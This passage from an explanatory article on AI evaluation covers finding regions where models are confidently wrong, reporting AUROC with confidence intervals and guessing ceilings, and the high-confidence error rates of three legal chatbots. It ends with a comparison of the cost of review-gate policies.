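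The algorithm then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a deduction for the effort of grading. The algorithm has a person grade one answer from each group, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the person grades more answers from that group. As a group runs out of ungraded answers, its older results count for less.

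In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats, so it learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search sampled heavily from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and less from a group of white cats. It did better than grading random answers or the least confident ones.

The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. The researchers point out that it would otherwise do no better than a blind search. Their tests suited this assumption, because in three of the four datasets they created the blind spot themselves by leaving groups of examples out of the training data. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the algorithmic and human methods. It approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules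 and gives workers a challenge based on each rule.

#### Checking a discovery on new questions

A search can also report a high-error region where there is none. Suppose an evaluator grades 20 answers from each of 100 groups, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. By chance, about one group will have six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. Any search that keeps returning to groups where it has found errors has this problem to some degree.

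The evaluator should write down a description of any group that seems likely to contain confident errors, draw a fresh random sample that fits the description, and estimate the error rate from the new answers only. The same precaution applies to patterns noticed in an audit or in the pages that workers submit.

### What to report for each region

Evaluations should report a region's AUROC with a confidence interval and the number of right and wrong answers used to compute it. If the model answered each question several times, the interval should reflect variation between questions, as Althoubi did by resampling whole questions. Resampling individual answers would treat eight answers to one question as eight independent pieces of evidence.

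Some apparent inversions come from software that reads a confidence signal in the wrong direction. High probability means confidence, but high entropy means doubt. Althoubi tested the direction of every signal because reversing one would turn an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28.

Faulty scoring can produce confident errors that the model never made. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering but scored only the first character of each response. Measured accuracy on a science test dropped by 72% to 88%, because the first character usually belonged to a word such as "Let" or "First". Extracting the final answer from the same responses recovered nearly all the loss. On three of the five tests, the software also failed to find a stated confidence in almost all of Mistral 7B's responses to one prompt wording. Evaluators should therefore read the most confident errors themselves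 and report how many answers had a usable confidence.

#### The guessing ceiling

On multiple-choice tests, a low AUROC may say more about the test than the confidence signal. A model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, and nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates the highest AUROC that this allows. If a model has accuracy a, the chance of guessing right is c, and the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, then the share of questions it knows is

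K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Known answers make up K ÷ a of its right answers, and a perfect signal ranks all of them above the wrong ones. The rest of the right answers are lucky guesses, which win only half of their comparisons with wrong answers. The ceiling is therefore

K ÷ a + ½ × (1 − K) × c ÷ a

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, where the chance of guessing right, c, is 0.25. It therefore knew about 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest AUROC it could reach was 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. The AUROC of its agreement was 0.605, which is poor compared with 1 but nearly halfway from 0.5 to 0.735.

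With ten options instead of four, the same accuracy would give an AUROC ceiling of 0.91. Comparing AUROC between a four-option region and a ten-option region is therefore misleading unless the evaluator reports both ceilings.

In all 16 combinations of model and test that Althoubi checked, AUROC stayed below the ceiling, but the ceiling depends on the assumption about guessing. If a model picks tempting wrong options with low confidence, its AUROC could exceed the ceiling. The formula also never gives a value below 0.5 for a model that does at least as well as chance, so guessing can explain why confidence is uninformative but not why it is inverted.

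#### The error rate above the threshold

AUROC covers all levels of confidence, but a gate depends on what happens above one threshold. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a measure closer to what a gate depends on, called the high-confidence error rate. Three chatbots each gave a verdict on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The error rate is the share of all 60 answers that were both wrong and rated at least 9.

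| System | Wrong | Wrong at 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 3% to 16% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8% to 26% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 21% to 44% |

The intervals, calculated here from the published counts, are wide because there were only 60 scenarios, but Meta AI's rate is clearly higher than ChatGPT's. None of Meta AI's errors had a confidence below 9, so flagging answers below 9 would have caught none of them.

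The rate's denominator is a weakness, because a system that rarely reported a 9 would have a low rate even if most of its 9s were wrong. Someone using a gate needs to know what share of the answers at 9 or above are wrong. Calculating that share requires the number of such answers, which John and colleagues don't give.

We also can't tell from the rate whether confidence was inverted. If Meta AI's reported average confidence of 9.1 covers all 60 answers, its right answers could have averaged anywhere from 8.7 to 9.1, while its wrong ones averaged between 9 and 10. So its confidence could have been clearly inverted or almost uninformative.

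Ten of the scenarios concerned a 2018 law that made it harder for courts to refuse to enforce a contract. Older judgments, which follow the previous rule, far outnumber newer ones. ChatGPT got 7 of the 10 right, Perplexity 6 and Meta AI 5, compared with 46, 40 and 36 of the other 50. Questions about recently amended laws would make a good region to sample, since a lawyer can recognise them without knowing the answers. But ten questions are too few to establish that any one system is less accurate on them, and John and colleagues designed these ten as traps. A random sample from the region would also include questions on which the old and new rules agree. The prompt may also have raised the chatbots' confidence, because it told them to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

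#### Results on the decision

The most useful figure for a developer is the gate's cost or saving in the region. The table again assumes that an error costs five times as much as a check and that reviewers correct every error they see. It uses the proportions from the invented example of 1,000 answers, with the cost of one check as the unit.

| Policy | Cost per 100 ordinary answers | Cost per 100 answers in the region |
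|---|---|---|
| Review only low-confidence answers | 50 | 320 |
| Review every answer | 100 | 100 |
| Accept every answer | 83 | 340 |

The gate is the cheapest policy for ordinary answers, but in the region it costs more than three times as much as reviewing everything. With 300 graded answers from the region, the 95% interval for the error rate above the threshold is about 69% to 81%, so the gate costs roughly 300 to 340 there. Even at the lower end, a developer should send every answer in the region to review.
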